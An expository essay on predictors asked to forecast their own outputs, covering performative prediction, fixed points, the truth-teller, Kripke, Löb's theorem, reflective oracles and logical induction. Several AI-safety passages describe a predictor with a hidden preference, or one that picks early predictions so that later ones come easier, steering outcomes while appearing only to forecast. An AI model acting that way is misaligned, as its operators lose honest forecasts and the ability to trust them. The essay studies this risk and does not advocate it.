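# Predictors That Forecast Their Own Outputs

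## What it means for a predictor to forecast its own output

Suppose someone asks a forecasting model, "Will your answer to this question be A or B?" The model cannot get this wrong, because whichever answer it gives becomes the correct one. It also cannot work out which answer to give by learning more about the world, because there is no correct answer until it gives one.

A *predictor* is a system that people build or train only to give accurate forecasts. The *target* of a forecast is the event or text that the forecast is about, and against which someone later checks it. In most forecasting, the target is independent of the forecast, as with tomorrow's rainfall or a paragraph that a stranger wrote last year, so aiming for accuracy is enough to determine what a good predictor will answer. The A-or-B question, however, is a *self-predicting question*, one whose target is the predictor's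 own answer to that same question. Either answer would be accurate, so something else, called a *tie-break*, must determine which one the predictor gives.

For nearly a century, economists have argued about forecasts that change the outcomes they predict, and logicians have studied sentences that refer to themselves for far longer. AI safety researchers took up the subject around 2019, because some hoped that a system that only predicts would be safer than one that acts. A predictor whose answers come true whatever they are makes that hope harder to defend.

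### How a forecast bears on its target

A *reaction function* f describes how a forecast affects its target. If the predictor forecasts a probability p for the target, the target then has probability f(p). The forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still right after the predictor has given it.

For tomorrow's weather, the reaction function is constant. If the chance of rain is 0.3, it stays at 0.3 whether the forecaster announces 0.1 or 0.9, so 0.3 is the only fixed point. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) contrasts weather, which forecasts do not affect, with a market, where traders act on forecasts, making each forecast an input to the process it describes.

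*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the chance of an event after a forecast of p is announced as f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b. Here b is the chance the event would have if the forecast had no influence on it, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of that influence. If a share has a 0.4 chance of rising without the forecast's influence and α is 0.5, announcing 0.8 brings in buyers and raises the chance to only 0.6. Announcing 0.2 lowers the chance to 0.3, and only a forecast of 0.4 equals the chance that results from announcing it.

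Some forecasts instead make the outcome they predict less likely. The same paper gives the example of an election in which a near-certain forecast of victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home, so confident forecasts move the true chance towards 0.5. Under its formula for this effect, a candidate who would otherwise have a 0.8 chance of winning drops to about 0.69 if the forecaster announces 0.8. The forecast that is still accurate after it is announced is about 0.73.

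In both examples the forecaster has to take its own influence into account, but there is still only one right answer. In other cases there are several. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein, 2023) gives the example of a highly trusted oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, which forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise; if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a similar example with numbers, in which a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed and her investors also read the answer. The reaction function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable. A forecast slightly below 0.8 makes the actual chance of success lower still, so a forecaster that keeps correcting towards the result ends up at 0.1. If it starts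 slightly above 0.8, the same corrections lead to 0.9.

If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one public forecast comes true, which makes it a fixed point. *Performative Prediction* (2023) retells the economist Herbert Simon's argument for this. In a square with the forecast along the bottom edge and the resulting outcome up the side, the two are equal on the diagonal. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, has to touch the diagonal somewhere. It may touch the diagonal more than once, so there may be several fixed points.

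The self-predicting question is the extreme case, where the line lies on the diagonal for its whole length. If the predictor announces a probability p of answering A and then answers A with that probability, f(p) = p for every p. This is an *unconstrained fixed point*, meaning that every possible forecast is consistent with its own effects. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses this identity function in a proof about how accuracy scores behave when forecasts influence events.

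The share-price formula becomes the identity only when the pull α is exactly 1. At any lower value, b is the only fixed point, but forecasts far from b can still be nearly correct. With α = 0.99 and b = 0.4, a forecast of 0.9 produces a true chance of 0.895. Detecting that gap of 0.005 at two standard errors would take roughly fifteen thousand outcomes. A question that is almost self-predicting therefore has a right answer in principle, but outcomes provide almost no evidence of whether a predictor has given it.

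In the contrarian case, there are two possible answers, A and B, and the target is always the opposite of the one the predictor gives, so no definite answer is right. Michael (2015), in *Introspective Forecasting*, treats this as a general obstacle to prediction, since a forecast may change the world in a way that makes the forecast wrong, and then identifies conditions under which a learner can still do well by a method akin to randomised trials. Using probabilities can also resolve the contradiction. If the predictor answers A with probability p, the target is A with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities are equal at p = 0.5. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which a machine asks an all-knowing oracle whether the machine is more likely to print 1 or 0, and then prints the reverse. Either definite reply would be false, so the oracle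 can be consistent only by replying at random with even odds, which makes the machine's chance of printing 1 exactly one half.

| What the forecast is about | Reaction function | Forecast 0.2 leads to | Forecast 0.9 leads to | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | f(p) = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rise of a share, forecast made public | f(p) = 0.5p + 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| The predictor's own answer | f(p) = p | 0.2 | 0.9 | every value |
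| The opposite of the predictor's answer | f(p) = 1 − p | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

### A question about oneself that has an answer

Some questions that a predictor faces about itself are not self-predicting. One example is "What would you output if someone gave you the prompt 'Name a French city'?" Suppose the model names Lyon seven times in ten when it receives that prompt. Its reply to the question about the prompt does not change that frequency. If the model replies that it would nearly always name Paris, it is wrong, and anyone can show this by running the prompt a few hundred times. The reaction function is constant, as it is for the weather. Such a question is *grounded*, meaning that its answer traces back to facts that do not involve that answer.

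The two sorts of question test different things, although they can look almost alike and people describe both as asking a model to predict itself. A grounded question about the model's behaviour measures the quality of its *self-model*, the part of its picture of the world that represents the predictor. A self-predicting question cannot measure that, because a model with no self-model would score perfectly. A grounded question becomes self-predicting only when the prompt it asks about is the question itself.

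### Language models read their own forecasts

Something close to the A-or-B question arises whenever a language model generates text. The model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In basic training, someone else has already written the next token, so the forecast cannot change it. To produce new text, a program draws a token according to the model's forecast, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so each forecast affects the text that the model has to continue. If the program draws tokens in exact proportion to the forecast, f(p) = p at every step. If it always takes the most likely token, a forecast of 0.6 becomes a certainty, which leaves 0 and 1 as fixed points but gives no reason to prefer either.

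A model continuing a newspaper article seems to be forecasting what a human author would have written next, so the token it happens to draw doesn't matter. This reading is less convincing in a conversation, where the text identifies the speaker as an AI and the words that follow will be the model's own. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are wary of this everyday use, and call it highly unsafe to ask a predictive model to predict itself or another AI system, since the system it predicts may not be safe. They also note that when people feed a model's output back into it step by step, a model with some tendency towards agency might choose its early predictions to make the later ones easier. Heitzig points to a related problem that Ortega and colleagues described in 2021, in which a sequence model can wrongly treat its own outputs as evidence about the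 world.

### From the Predict-O-Matic to oracles with several answers

The current discussion goes back to *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story that the AI researcher Abram Demski published in 2019. A company has a machine that learns to predict almost anything. Its staff disagree about what the machine will do, and none of them turns out to be completely right. An intern points out that several forecasts may each come true if the machine gives them, so the machine will have to choose between them somehow. An engineer argues that the prediction is not really separate from the predicted event, so asking how likely the event is given the prediction amounts to asking how likely an event is given itself. A mathematician replies that the learning procedure only moves outputs closer to what has happened in the past, so it need not arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast and could just as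 easily cycle between forecasts. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market.

John Maxwell (2019) replied within days, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, that the danger depended on an assumption about self-awareness. Maxwell argued that current learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, and that a predictor might well represent a machine called the Predict-O-Matic without giving that machine a special place in its picture of the world. Commenters objected that training favours compact models, and that a model could save space by using one mechanism both to make predictions and to represent the predictor.

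Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how a predictor could reach a self-fulfilling answer without knowing that the answer is its own, two things the first round of debate had conflated. Suppose a predictor believes only that some forecasting machine, not necessarily itself, is always right. It drafts a story of the future in which that machine announces X, works out that the announcement would lead to a different result, and rewrites the story so that the machine announces that result instead. It repeats this until the announcement and the result agree, at which point it has found a fixed point. The same thing could happen if operators asked the same question repeatedly and the predictor learned its previous answer each time. In a reply to a reader, Maxwell allowed that the rewriting might not always reach a fixed point.

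By 2023 researchers were asking this question about language models rather than a fictional machine. Hubinger and colleagues observed that when a model is trained on historical text, its predictions never influence that text, so training doesn't reward it for taking such influence into account. The training data also contains no case where its predictions should have influenced the text but did not, so training doesn't reward it for ignoring the influence either. What the model does in use therefore depends on how it generalises. Hudson and Treutlein called a predictor *consequence-blind* if it ignores every effect that its forecast has on whether the forecast comes true. They considered this ideal for safety, but thought it unlikely to arise by default and knew of no training process that would make it more likely.

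Two papers from 2026 address this question for systems intended to have no aims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish between honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause, and being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. They want a system that only predicts honestly, including when it forecasts the effects of its own published answers. Heitzig, who presents his work as a complement to theirs, accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since that is why people consult it. He is concerned that the oracle must still choose its answer, because several are usually self-consistent and "choosing among them is an act." He proposes that the oracle report a set of values by a fixed rule, so that it has nothing to choose.

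When a model has to answer A or B and either answer would be true, several things could determine which one it gives. The scoring rule may favour some fixed points over others. The training procedure may also settle the answer by accident. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* describes methods that repeatedly refit the forecast to its last result, and where these end up depends partly on where they start. The model may have a built-in bias towards, say, the letter A. Or it may have a *hidden preference*, meaning that its choice depends on what the answer brings about, although it was meant to optimise only for accuracy. A further question is whether choosing an answer makes the predictor a *decision-maker*, which selects among the outputs it treats as available according to what they lead to. A bias towards the letter A does not fit that description, while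 a hidden preference seems to. It is much less clear what to call a predictor that correctly identifies the answer as its own, works out that either would be true, and has to give one.

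## The sentence that says it is true

Logicians have long known the sentence "This sentence is true", which they call the *truth-teller*. It has the same structure as the A-or-B question. If we call it true, it describes itself correctly, and if we call it false, it describes itself wrongly, so either label turns out to be right. Yablo (2015), in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, remarks that we can give it whichever value we like "and that assignment will bear itself out."

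The *liar*, "This sentence is not true", has no consistent truth value, while the truth-teller can consistently be either true or false. If the liar is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it describes itself correctly and so is true. It therefore resembles the contrarian question, whose target is always the opposite of the predictor's answer. The truth-teller resembles the self-predicting question, most closely when that question is "Will you answer yes to this question?"

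### Kripke's construction on four sentences

Most later work on such sentences starts from *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke imagines explaining the word "true" to someone who has never met it. The learner's only instruction is to call a sentence true exactly when he would assert the sentence itself, and to deny that it is true exactly when he would deny the sentence. He can't apply this to every sentence at once, because some already contain the word "true", so he has to begin with those that don't and work upwards.

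A toy language of four sentences is enough to show the procedure:

- Snow: "Snow is white."
- Report: "The sentence Snow is true."
- Liar: "The sentence Liar is not true."
- Teller: "The sentence Teller is true."

The learner keeps a list of true sentences and a list of false ones, both empty at the start. In each round, he evaluates every sentence using the lists as they stood when the round began. He evaluates "X is true" as true if X is on the true list and as false if X is on the false list. If X is on neither list, both "X is true" and "X is not true" stay undecided. At the end of the round, he records the results in the lists.

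In the first round he can decide only Snow, by looking at snow. Report stays undecided, because Snow was on neither list when the round began. In the second round Snow is on the true list, so he adds Report to it. The third round changes nothing, and neither will any later round, because Liar and Teller can each be decided only if they are already on a list.

The procedure has now reached a fixed point, much like a forecast with f(p) = p, because another round of evaluation returns the same pair of lists. Kripke proves that his procedure always reaches one. A sentence never leaves a list once it is on it, and a language has only so many sentences, so eventually the rounds add nothing new. He calls the result the smallest or *least* fixed point, because every sentence on one of its lists is on the same list in every other fixed point.

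To find the others, the learner can start with a sentence already on one of the lists. If he puts Teller on the true list before the first round, he finds it there when he evaluates it, so it comes out true and stays there. If he starts it on the false list, it comes out false and stays there. This doesn't work for Liar, which never settles because it comes out false when it is on the true list and true when it is on the false list.

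| Sentence | After round 1 | Least fixed point (round 2 onwards) | Fixed point if Teller starts as true | Fixed point if Teller starts as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | true | true | true | true |
| Report | undecided | true | true | true |
| Liar | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Teller | undecided | undecided | true | false |

The toy language has only these three fixed points. Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a value in the least fixed point. This definition makes precise the idea of an answer that traces back to facts not involving that answer. Snow and Report are grounded. He calls a sentence *paradoxical* if it has no value in any fixed point. Liar is paradoxical, while Teller is neither grounded nor paradoxical.

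Some ungrounded sentences are less arbitrary than the truth-teller. Kripke's example is "Either this sentence or its negation is true". It has no value in the least fixed point, but some larger fixed points make it true and none makes it false. If it were false, its negation would be true, which would make the sentence true. Kripke calls a fixed point *intrinsic* if no other fixed point conflicts with any value it assigns, and a sentence has an intrinsic value if some intrinsic fixed point gives it one. The either-or sentence is intrinsically true. The truth-teller has no intrinsic value, because some fixed points make it true and others make it false. As the logician Fitting notes, it therefore lacks a value even in the largest intrinsic fixed point, which assigns as many values as possible without an arbitrary choice.

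A predictor can face questions with one self-consistent answer or several, where a self-consistent answer is one that is still correct once the predictor gives it. Only questions with several produce a tie. If there is just one, the predictor has no choice to make, even if no outside fact supplies the answer, so ungroundedness alone doesn't produce a tie.

### Three verdicts on the truth-teller

Someone who stops at the least fixed point will conclude that the truth-teller has no truth value, because the rule for using "true" never produces one and any value we added would be our own invention. Kripke thinks the least fixed point is probably the most natural model of the ordinary concept, but he makes no firm recommendation and doubts whether there is a fact about which fixed point English uses.

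Leaving the sentence without a truth value also hides how it differs from the liar. Castaldo (2021) points out in *Fixed-point models for paradoxical predicates* that the least fixed point treats the two sentences alike, although the liar has no consistent value and the truth-teller has two. The difference appears only in a comparison of the whole range of fixed points.

Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently proposed a different approach, the *revision theory*, which Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out at length in 1993. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* explains, it starts with a guess at every sentence's truth value, works out which sentences would be true if the guess were right, and uses the result as the next guess. The liar alternates between true and not true forever, while the truth-teller keeps its value from the first guess.

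This procedure sometimes finds an answer where Kripke's finds none. The encyclopedia gives an example with three sentences: the first states that at least one of the other two is true, the second that the first is true, and the third that the first is not true. Suppose the opening guess makes all three false. One revision makes only the third true, the next makes the first and third true, and the one after that makes the first and second true and the third false. Further revisions change nothing, and every other opening guess leads to the same result. On most versions of Kripke's approach, all three sentences stay undecided because they are only about one another's truth.

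The truth-teller's verdict depends entirely on the opening guess, and revision theorists disagree about how to handle this. Yablo illustrates the difference with a related sentence, "Everything I say is true", spoken by someone whose other statements are all true. Gupta considers every opening guess. Some lead to the sentence being true and others don't, so he gives it no overall verdict. Herzberger always starts by supposing that nothing is true, and the sentence then stays false through every revision. The truth-teller would also come out false on his method, but only because he chose that start. Similarly, a training method that always begins from the same settings could make a predictor answer the A-or-B question consistently, but the consistency would be no evidence that its answer was better than the other one.

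Roy Sorensen rejects the assumption behind both approaches, that a sentence can have a truth value only if something gives it one. According to *Truthmaker Gaps and the No-No Paradox* (Greenough, 2011), he claims that the truth-teller is either true or false, that nothing in the world makes it so, and that nobody could possibly know which it is. He accepts this because he wants to keep ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false, and to dismiss as few apparently meaningful statements as possible. His larger purpose is to defend the view that vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries, so that there is an exact moment at which it stops being "around noon". Such boundaries seem less strange if the truth-teller has a truth value that nothing fixes.

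Yablo is interested in the sentence "Everything I say is true", which he thinks has a better claim to being true than the truth-teller does. If the speaker's other statements are true, the sentence can consistently be called either true or false. But its truth would depend partly on those other statements, and so on facts about the world, whereas its falsity would depend only on itself. Yablo proposes counting such a sentence as true when only its truth depends on the facts in this way.

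A question to a predictor can have the same structure. Suppose it has answered yes nine times today, and someone asks, "Will all ten of your answers today be yes, including this one?" Either reply will be correct. By Yablo's standard, the nine earlier answers support "yes" but not "no", though both replies would get the same score for accuracy. In the plain A-or-B question, there are no earlier answers to support either option.

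### Why symmetry does not break the tie

Philosophers have tested whether symmetry can settle such cases, that is, whether two options must be treated alike if nothing distinguishes them. Their test case is a pair of sentences that goes back to the medieval logician Jean Buridan, and that Sorensen calls the *no-no paradox*. Weatherson's *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"* describes it as a card with the same words on both sides: "The sentence on the other side of this card is false." The two sides can't both be true, since each would then be false, and they can't both be false, since each would then be true. So one is true and the other false, but nothing indicates which.

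The philosopher Laurence Goldstein concluded that neither sentence has a truth value. Each makes the same claim about the other, so any reason to call one true is equally a reason to call the other true. If they had truth values, the values would have to be the same, but consistency requires them to differ. Sorensen replied that Goldstein assumes something makes the true sentence true. If nothing does, there is no reason that would also apply to the other sentence, so the two can have different truth values.

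Woodbridge and Armour-Garb (2005), in *Semantic Pathology and the Open Pair*, show that the difficulty remains without the symmetry. In their example, P is "Q is false", and Q is "If Q is false, then P is false". The assignment is consistent if Q is true and P is false, and also if Q is false and P is true. Goldstein's argument does not apply because the two sentences have different forms, yet the choice between the two assignments is as open as before.

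Woodbridge and Armour-Garb also build a pair against Sorensen. In this pair, consistency requires that something in the world makes the true sentence true, whichever sentence that is. It remains completely open which one is true, so Sorensen can't blame the uncertainty on the absence of such a thing. Graham Priest's approach doesn't help either. He accepts that some sentences are both true and false, and would say this of both sides of the card. He could say the same of the sentences in the asymmetric pairs, but he could equally give them different values, and he has no reason to prefer either option. Woodbridge and Armour-Garb conclude from their examples that all three philosophers have also failed to explain the card, because a good explanation should cover its close variants. That requirement is open to dispute, but the examples do show that symmetry wasn't the source of the problem.

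The same goes for predictors. When f(p) = p for every p, every forecast is accurate. If the labels A and B are interchangeable, symmetry gives an unbiased predictor some reason to choose 0.5. But if the options are "Paris" and the name of any other city, they aren't interchangeable, so symmetry no longer gives a reason to choose 0.5, even though every forecast is still accurate.

### Where the comparison with a predictor breaks down

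The comparison holds for consistency, since either verdict on the truth-teller bears itself out, just as any answer to a self-predicting question does. (The similar-looking sentence "I am provable" is a different matter, because the rules of proof allow it only one value.)

But a sentence can lack a truth value forever, whereas a predictor that must answer will produce some output. Physical causes, such as the numbers stored in the model, the wording of the question and perhaps a random draw, determine whether it answers A or B, although no fact made either answer right beforehand.

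This difference affects how well each verdict on the truth-teller applies to the predictor. The claim that the truth-teller has no value fits the predictor before it answers, but not after. Sorensen's claim fits badly, because the predictor's answer has a cause and anyone can read the answer. The revision theory fits best, since it makes the value depend on a starting point, and a real predictor always has one. The engineers and training data have already fixed that starting point, intentionally or not, whereas a theorist picks the one for the truth-teller.

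An outside observer is also in a better position than the predictor. *Pointers to Truth* (Gaifman, 1992) opens with a similar case. Jack says that what he is saying now is nonsense, and Jill agrees that what he has just said is nonsense. Jack seems to have spoken nonsense, while Jill has made a sensible remark in almost the same words. Similarly, a second model that forecasts how the first will answer the A-or-B question has an ordinary forecasting problem, as long as the first model doesn't see the forecast. The second model could run a copy of the first many times and count the answers.

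The first model can't settle its answer like this, because predicting its answer is part of producing it. Yablo draws what a claim depends on as a branching tree. For a sentence like Report, the branch ends at the colour of snow. For the truth-teller, the tree is a single branch on which the same claim repeats without end. A predictor that tries to find its answer by first predicting it starts down the same branch, but a computer has limited time, so at some point it stops and the state it has reached produces the output.

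### Whether abstaining is the least fixed point

Kripke's procedure suggests that a predictor should answer a question when facts independent of its answer settle it, and leave it blank otherwise. A predictor that declines to choose between A and B is neither right nor wrong, much like a sentence that appears on neither of the learner's lists.

The match depends on how people word the question. If they ask, "Will you answer A, answer B or decline?", then declining also comes true if the predictor does it, so the tie is among three options instead of two. Logicians call this pattern *revenge*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) describes it as a case where the notions introduced to solve a paradox make it possible to state a new one. For example, someone who escapes "This sentence is false" by allowing sentences that are neither true nor false still has to deal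 with "This sentence is not true".

Kripke's learner has a related difficulty. He can keep the truth-teller off both lists, but he can't say that it is not true, because his instruction lets him deny that a sentence is true only when he would deny the sentence itself. Kripke accepts that describing what the procedure leaves out requires a richer language, which speakers get only by reflecting on the procedure from outside. At the least fixed point, then, someone else can see that the truth-teller is on neither list, but the learner doesn't state that it has no answer. For a predictor, the closest equivalent is an operator or a surrounding program that withdraws the question, or that accepts silence without treating it as an answer.

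A blank can also become an answer later. Kripke describes a way of "closing off" the word "true", by ruling that it does not apply to any sentence outside the list of true sentences. The truth-teller then becomes false, because it describes itself as true but wasn't on the list. A program that records silence as "no" makes the same change to a predictor's blank. If the question was "Will you answer yes?" and the predictor stayed silent, the recorded "no" is a definite and correct answer.

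A predictor that follows this policy must also recognise which questions to leave blank, and their wording may not show this. In Kripke's example, a man called Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Ordinarily we could check this by going through the assertions. But suppose Nixon's assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, except for his claim that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, his remark is paradoxical, even if neither man knows it. Kripke concludes that no test of form or meaning can separate the safe sentences from the others in advance. A predictor has the same problem with the question "What will the last answer on this page be?", which is an ordinary question unless it is the last one on the page.

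## Proof systems and idealised reasoners asked about themselves

If we replace "true" with "provable" in the truth-teller, we get "This sentence is provable", which looks just as undetermined, since we can suppose that it is provable or that it isn't without an obvious contradiction. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a system of arithmetic can prove such a sentence, or whether the sentence is *independent*, meaning that the system can neither prove nor disprove it. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that the system can prove it.

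Arithmetic can express such a sentence because logicians assign a number to every formula. A statement about numbers can then also be about formulas, including itself. Kurt Gödel used this method in 1931 to build the opposite sentence, "This sentence is not provable", which a consistent system cannot prove.

### Löb's theorem

For any sentence S, Löb's theorem states that if a system proves "If S is provable, then S", it also proves S. A consistent system can therefore prove this conditional only for sentences it can already prove. We might expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every S, since the conditional means that if the system proves S, S is true. Henkin's sentence is equivalent to the claim that it is provable, so the system proves the conditional for that sentence and therefore proves the sentence itself.

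The proof uses a helper sentence L, which states "If L is provable, then S." It also relies on the system's ability to check proofs, which means that whenever the system can prove a sentence, it can also prove that the sentence is provable.

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and since L states that S follows from this, it can prove S.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "If L is provable, then S is provable."
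3. By assumption, it also proves "If S is provable, then S." Together these give "If L is provable, then S", which is L. The system has therefore proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 1 shows that S is provable too.

Löb notes that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) uses a version of the paradox to prove that Santa Claus exists. The paradox arises for truth because we accept "If S is true, then S" for every sentence S, including false ones. A consistent proof system avoids it because it proves "If S is provable, then S" only for some sentences.

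The truth-teller can consistently be true or false, but Henkin's sentence can only be true. *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (Halbach, 2021) states that, on the standard definition of provability, any two sentences equivalent to their own provability are equivalent to each other. "0 = 0" is one such sentence because it is both true and provable, so Henkin's sentence is equivalent to it and is also true and provable.

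### Kreisel's provable and disprovable versions

In 1953, before Löb found his proof, Georg Kreisel replied to Henkin that the answer depends on how the system expresses provability. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, present Kreisel's result using two simpler examples that Henkin suggested.

In the first example, a sentence is *listed* if it is provable or is the sentence T, where T states "T is listed." The system proves T at once, because the definition lists T by name. In the second, a sentence is *approved* if it is provable and is not the sentence U, where U states "U is approved." The system disproves U at once, because the definition excludes U by name.

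Both definitions cover the same sentences as ordinary provability. Including T makes no difference because T is already provable, and neither does excluding U, because a consistent system cannot prove a sentence it disproves. Kreisel's test for whether a formula expresses provability depended only on which sentences the system could prove the formula applied to, so both definitions passed.

Henkin objected that "provable or identical to T" is a different claim from "provable", even if the two always apply to the same sentences. Most logicians have sided with him. With the standard definition, Löb's answer holds however they number the formulas. But Halbach shows that Kreisel's result also depended on how the sentence came to refer to itself. If we apply Gödel's usual method to "approved", with the standard definition of provability inside it, the resulting sentence is provable instead of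 disprovable. Albert Visser and Lavinia Picollo found other unusual definitions for which even Gödel's method gives a disprovable or independent sentence.

The verdict depends much more on these details for truth-tellers in arithmetic, which use a notion of truth that covers only sentences of a certain form. Halbach and Visser suggest that the robustness of Löb's answer "may be more the exception than the rule." Someone who asks a predictor about "the answer you will give" could run into the same problem, because two descriptions of that answer might agree in every case and still lead the predictor to different conclusions about itself.

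### A program that looks for a proof of its own answer

Löb's theorem lets us work out what a simple program does, although his paper does not discuss programs. The program has one instruction: "If it is provable that I return A, return A; otherwise return B."

The code ensures that if there is a proof that the program returns A, then the program returns A. A standard system of arithmetic can prove this conditional, which is the one Löb's theorem requires, with "the program returns A" as S. The system therefore proves that the program returns A. When the program searches for such a proof, it finds one and returns A.

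If we swap the labels, the instruction becomes "If it is provable that I return B, return B; otherwise return A." The same argument shows that this program returns B. Both programs correctly establish what they will return before they return it, and both have the same evidence about the world. They differ only in which answer the code checks for a proof of, and that choice determines the output.

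The program also avoids the endless regress that occurs when a predictor tries to find its answer by first predicting that answer. A proof about the code is finite, and the program can find one without simulating itself.

A contrarian version follows the rule "If it is provable that I return A, return B; otherwise return A." If there were a proof that it returned A, it would return B, and the system would have proved something false. Assuming the system proves only truths, there is no such proof, so the program returns A and the system can never prove that it does. This version needs a perfect test of what is provable, because a program that merely searched for a proof would search forever. An outside observer who trusts the system to prove only truths can still predict the program's output.

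### Reflective oracles

A proof system gives definite verdicts, but forecasters usually give probabilities. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, studied how programs could find out the exact probabilities of one another's outputs, even when the programs depend on each other. They begin with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

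Suppose the players are programs with unlimited computing power, no randomness and access to each other's code. If the first is going to play heads, the second will predict this and play tails. The first will predict that and play tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. No pair of definite moves is consistent. The programs can't work out their moves by running each other either, because each would simulate the other forever.

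Fallenstein and colleagues replace simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can query while it runs. Each query specifies a machine M and a probability p. The oracle outputs 1 if M's chance of returning 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may output 0 or 1 at random, with any odds. The oracle is *reflective* because its outputs are correct even for machines that query it.

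Random replies let the oracle handle machines that do the opposite of what it predicts, such as the one described earlier that returns the reverse of the oracle's reply. If the oracle gives each reply with equal probability, that machine returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may reply at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can meet these conditions for all such machines at once. They imagine a table that lists how likely the oracle is to give each reply and how likely each machine is to return 1. We can correct any table by working out which replies would be right given those outputs, and which outputs would follow from those replies. A reflective oracle corresponds to a table that this correction can leave unchanged.

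The square with its diagonal shows why such a table exists. If an oracle had to reply definitely, the graph of its replies would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and a graph with a jump can miss the diagonal. Random replies at the threshold fill the jump with a vertical line, so the graph is unbroken and must meet the diagonal. The full proof applies the same idea to infinitely many questions together, using an extension of a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani.

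The theorem guarantees at least one oracle, but there may be several. Take the self-confirming machine M := O(M, 1/2), which asks whether its own chance of returning 1 is greater than one half and returns whatever the oracle replies. Let q be that chance:

- If q is above one half, the oracle must always reply 1, so q = 1.
- If q is below one half, the oracle must always reply 0, so q = 0.
- If q is exactly one half, the oracle may reply at random, and fair odds make q = 1/2.

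All three values are consistent, and the definition of a reflective oracle contains no rule for choosing among them.

A plain self-predicting question allows every probability, while M allows only three, because M asks about a single threshold. Suppose the machine instead picks one of ten thresholds at random (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), asks whether its chance of returning 1 is above that threshold, and returns the reply. If its chance is 0.3, three of the ten thresholds lie below it, so the machine returns 1 with probability 0.3. The same holds for every multiple of 0.05, which gives 21 consistent answers. As the thresholds become more numerous and closer together, the consistent answers fill the range from 0 to 1 more densely, approaching the case where every probability is consistent.

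A form of this difficulty also arises in game theory. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose two friends who can't contact each other must each go to either the station or the museum, and they care only about meeting. They are in equilibrium if both go to the station, both go to the museum, or each decides by tossing a fair coin. These three equilibria correspond to M's three solutions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose by consulting a reflective oracle always play an equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to it. Choosing a reflective oracle therefore includes choosing an equilibrium, and the theory gives no general rule for that choice.

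Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to construct the replies for some finite sets of questions. They turn the questions into a game and run any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria. If the game has several equilibria, the algorithm determines which one becomes the oracle's answer. The details of a procedure that adjusts an oracle step by step would also determine which equilibrium is chosen.

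An exact reflective oracle is an idealisation, but later work has brought the idea closer to ordinary computation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct game strategies that are *limit-computable*. For such a strategy, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right values, although it may never be able to detect that they have settled.

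### Logical inductors

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a reasoning algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. For example, if there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit is 7. A computer could run the algorithm, but the researchers consider it impractical.

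The reasoner's probabilities act as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means a price of 30 cents. The reasoner updates its prices every day, and imaginary traders buy and sell at those prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices contained a lasting error that such a strategy could detect, a trader could keep profiting from it.

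Some of the statements are about the prices themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, given a series of claims such as "The price of this share will be above 70 cents on day n", an inductor eventually assigns probabilities close to 1 to the true claims and close to 0 to the false ones. The guarantee excludes prices within a small margin of the boundary, and this margin shrinks over time.

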